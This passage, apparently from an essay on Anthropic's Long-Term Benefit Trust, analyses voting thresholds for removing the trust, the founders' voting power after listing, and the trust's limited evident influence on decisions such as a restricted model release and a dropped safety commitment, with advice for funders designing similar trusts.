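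Suppose the same 85% threshold applied to all the general votes after the listing. Everyone other than the founders would have at most 49.9% and could not remove the trust without them. To remove it, the founders would need another 34.9% of the total, which is about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9).

The table adds a third case, in which only Class A shares count. Each founder owns about 240 million of them. Together the founders have around 1.7 billion, or roughly 15% of the Class A total on the estimate above.

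| Founders' share of the votes that count | Support needed from other voters if the founders oppose removal | Support needed if the founders favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3%, before the listing | 98% | 83% |
| 50.1%, from the Class F share alone | Impossible | 70% |
| About 15%, if only Class A counts | Practically everyone | 82% |

The second row leaves out the founders' own Class A shares. If the founders also voted those shares for removal, they would have about 57.5% of the total vote and would need only about 65% of the remaining votes.

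The founders' share would therefore completely protect the trust from outside investors, as long as the founders support the trust. It would also make the founders a greater threat if they turned against the trust, because they would need fewer allies. The effect of a removal clause that refers to a percentage of "all votes" can change whenever the company creates a new class of stock. An early funder should ask for a clause that names the shares that count and excludes any later class with extra votes.

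The 85% threshold may not apply to the listed company. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, they would not need the support of the public stockholders. Anyone relying on the trust should take the current threshold from the "Description of Capital Stock" in Anthropic's final prospectus, and check whether the founders' share and the employees' stock count towards it. Stokel-Walker thinks changing the structure is still difficult because several groups have to agree.

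The trust is probably strongest in a dispute between Anthropic's leaders and its outside investors. The founders could block the investors' proposals in a general vote, and the directors elected by the trust could protect management in the boardroom. The trust looks much weaker if its directors want to slow down and the founders do not. It could try to replace Dario Amodei, but the founders could ask employees to help overrule it, and those employees own stock that might lose value if he left.

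Safety funders who trust the founders may find this acceptable, since the founders could refuse investors who wanted faster releases. Tallinn's approach at Anthropic, backing people he respected and not asking for control, fits that view. But a guardian is mainly useful if the people in charge change their minds or make a serious mistake. A funder who wants protection against that should make sure the founders' votes cannot help remove the guardian.

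### What the trust has changed

The trust has appointed directors to Anthropic's board whom investors did not choose, but there is little evidence that it has changed the company's decisions. Most of these directors have been experienced executives whom an ordinary company might also have wanted, and it is unknown whether the founders would have picked different people.

The trust reportedly played a part in the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, so they may well have discussed this one. But there seems to be no public evidence that Anthropic's executives dropped plans for a wider release because of the trust. Dario Amodei and his colleagues had often argued for caution with dangerous models, and might have reached the same decision without it.

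The trust filled its fourth board seat in the same month, so its majority was too new to have shaped most of the work behind the release. Anthropic could settle part of the question by publishing what its executives proposed, when they consulted the trustees, and what changed afterwards.

Anthropic's change to its safety policy two months earlier is a more awkward case. The company had promised to hold back more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, the date given in *The Trust*, an unsigned blog post. Under the earlier policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, but it did not need the trust's consent. Directors elected by the trust did not become a majority until seven weeks later.

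The trustees may have agreed with the change. A lab that stops by itself might let less careful competitors take the lead, and Anthropic now says that any slowdown should cover the whole industry. If the trustees agreed for that reason, the change shows neither that they were weak nor that they steered the company. If they objected, their advice did not save one of the company's best-known safety promises. Neither the trust nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly which happened.

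The trust may have gained another way to check the company's judgment. *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai) reports that the trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Such a review would make the trustees less dependent on the company's staff, which is especially useful because few trustees have worked on frontier models. The public would benefit more if the reviewers could also publish their main findings.

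A funder setting up a similar trust should require the company to get the trustees' written consent, as well as their advice, before it weakens a safety commitment. If the founders won't accept that, the trust could have the right to publish any objection 30 days before the change takes effect. Employees, customers and directors would then know that the trustees disagreed while the company could still reconsider.
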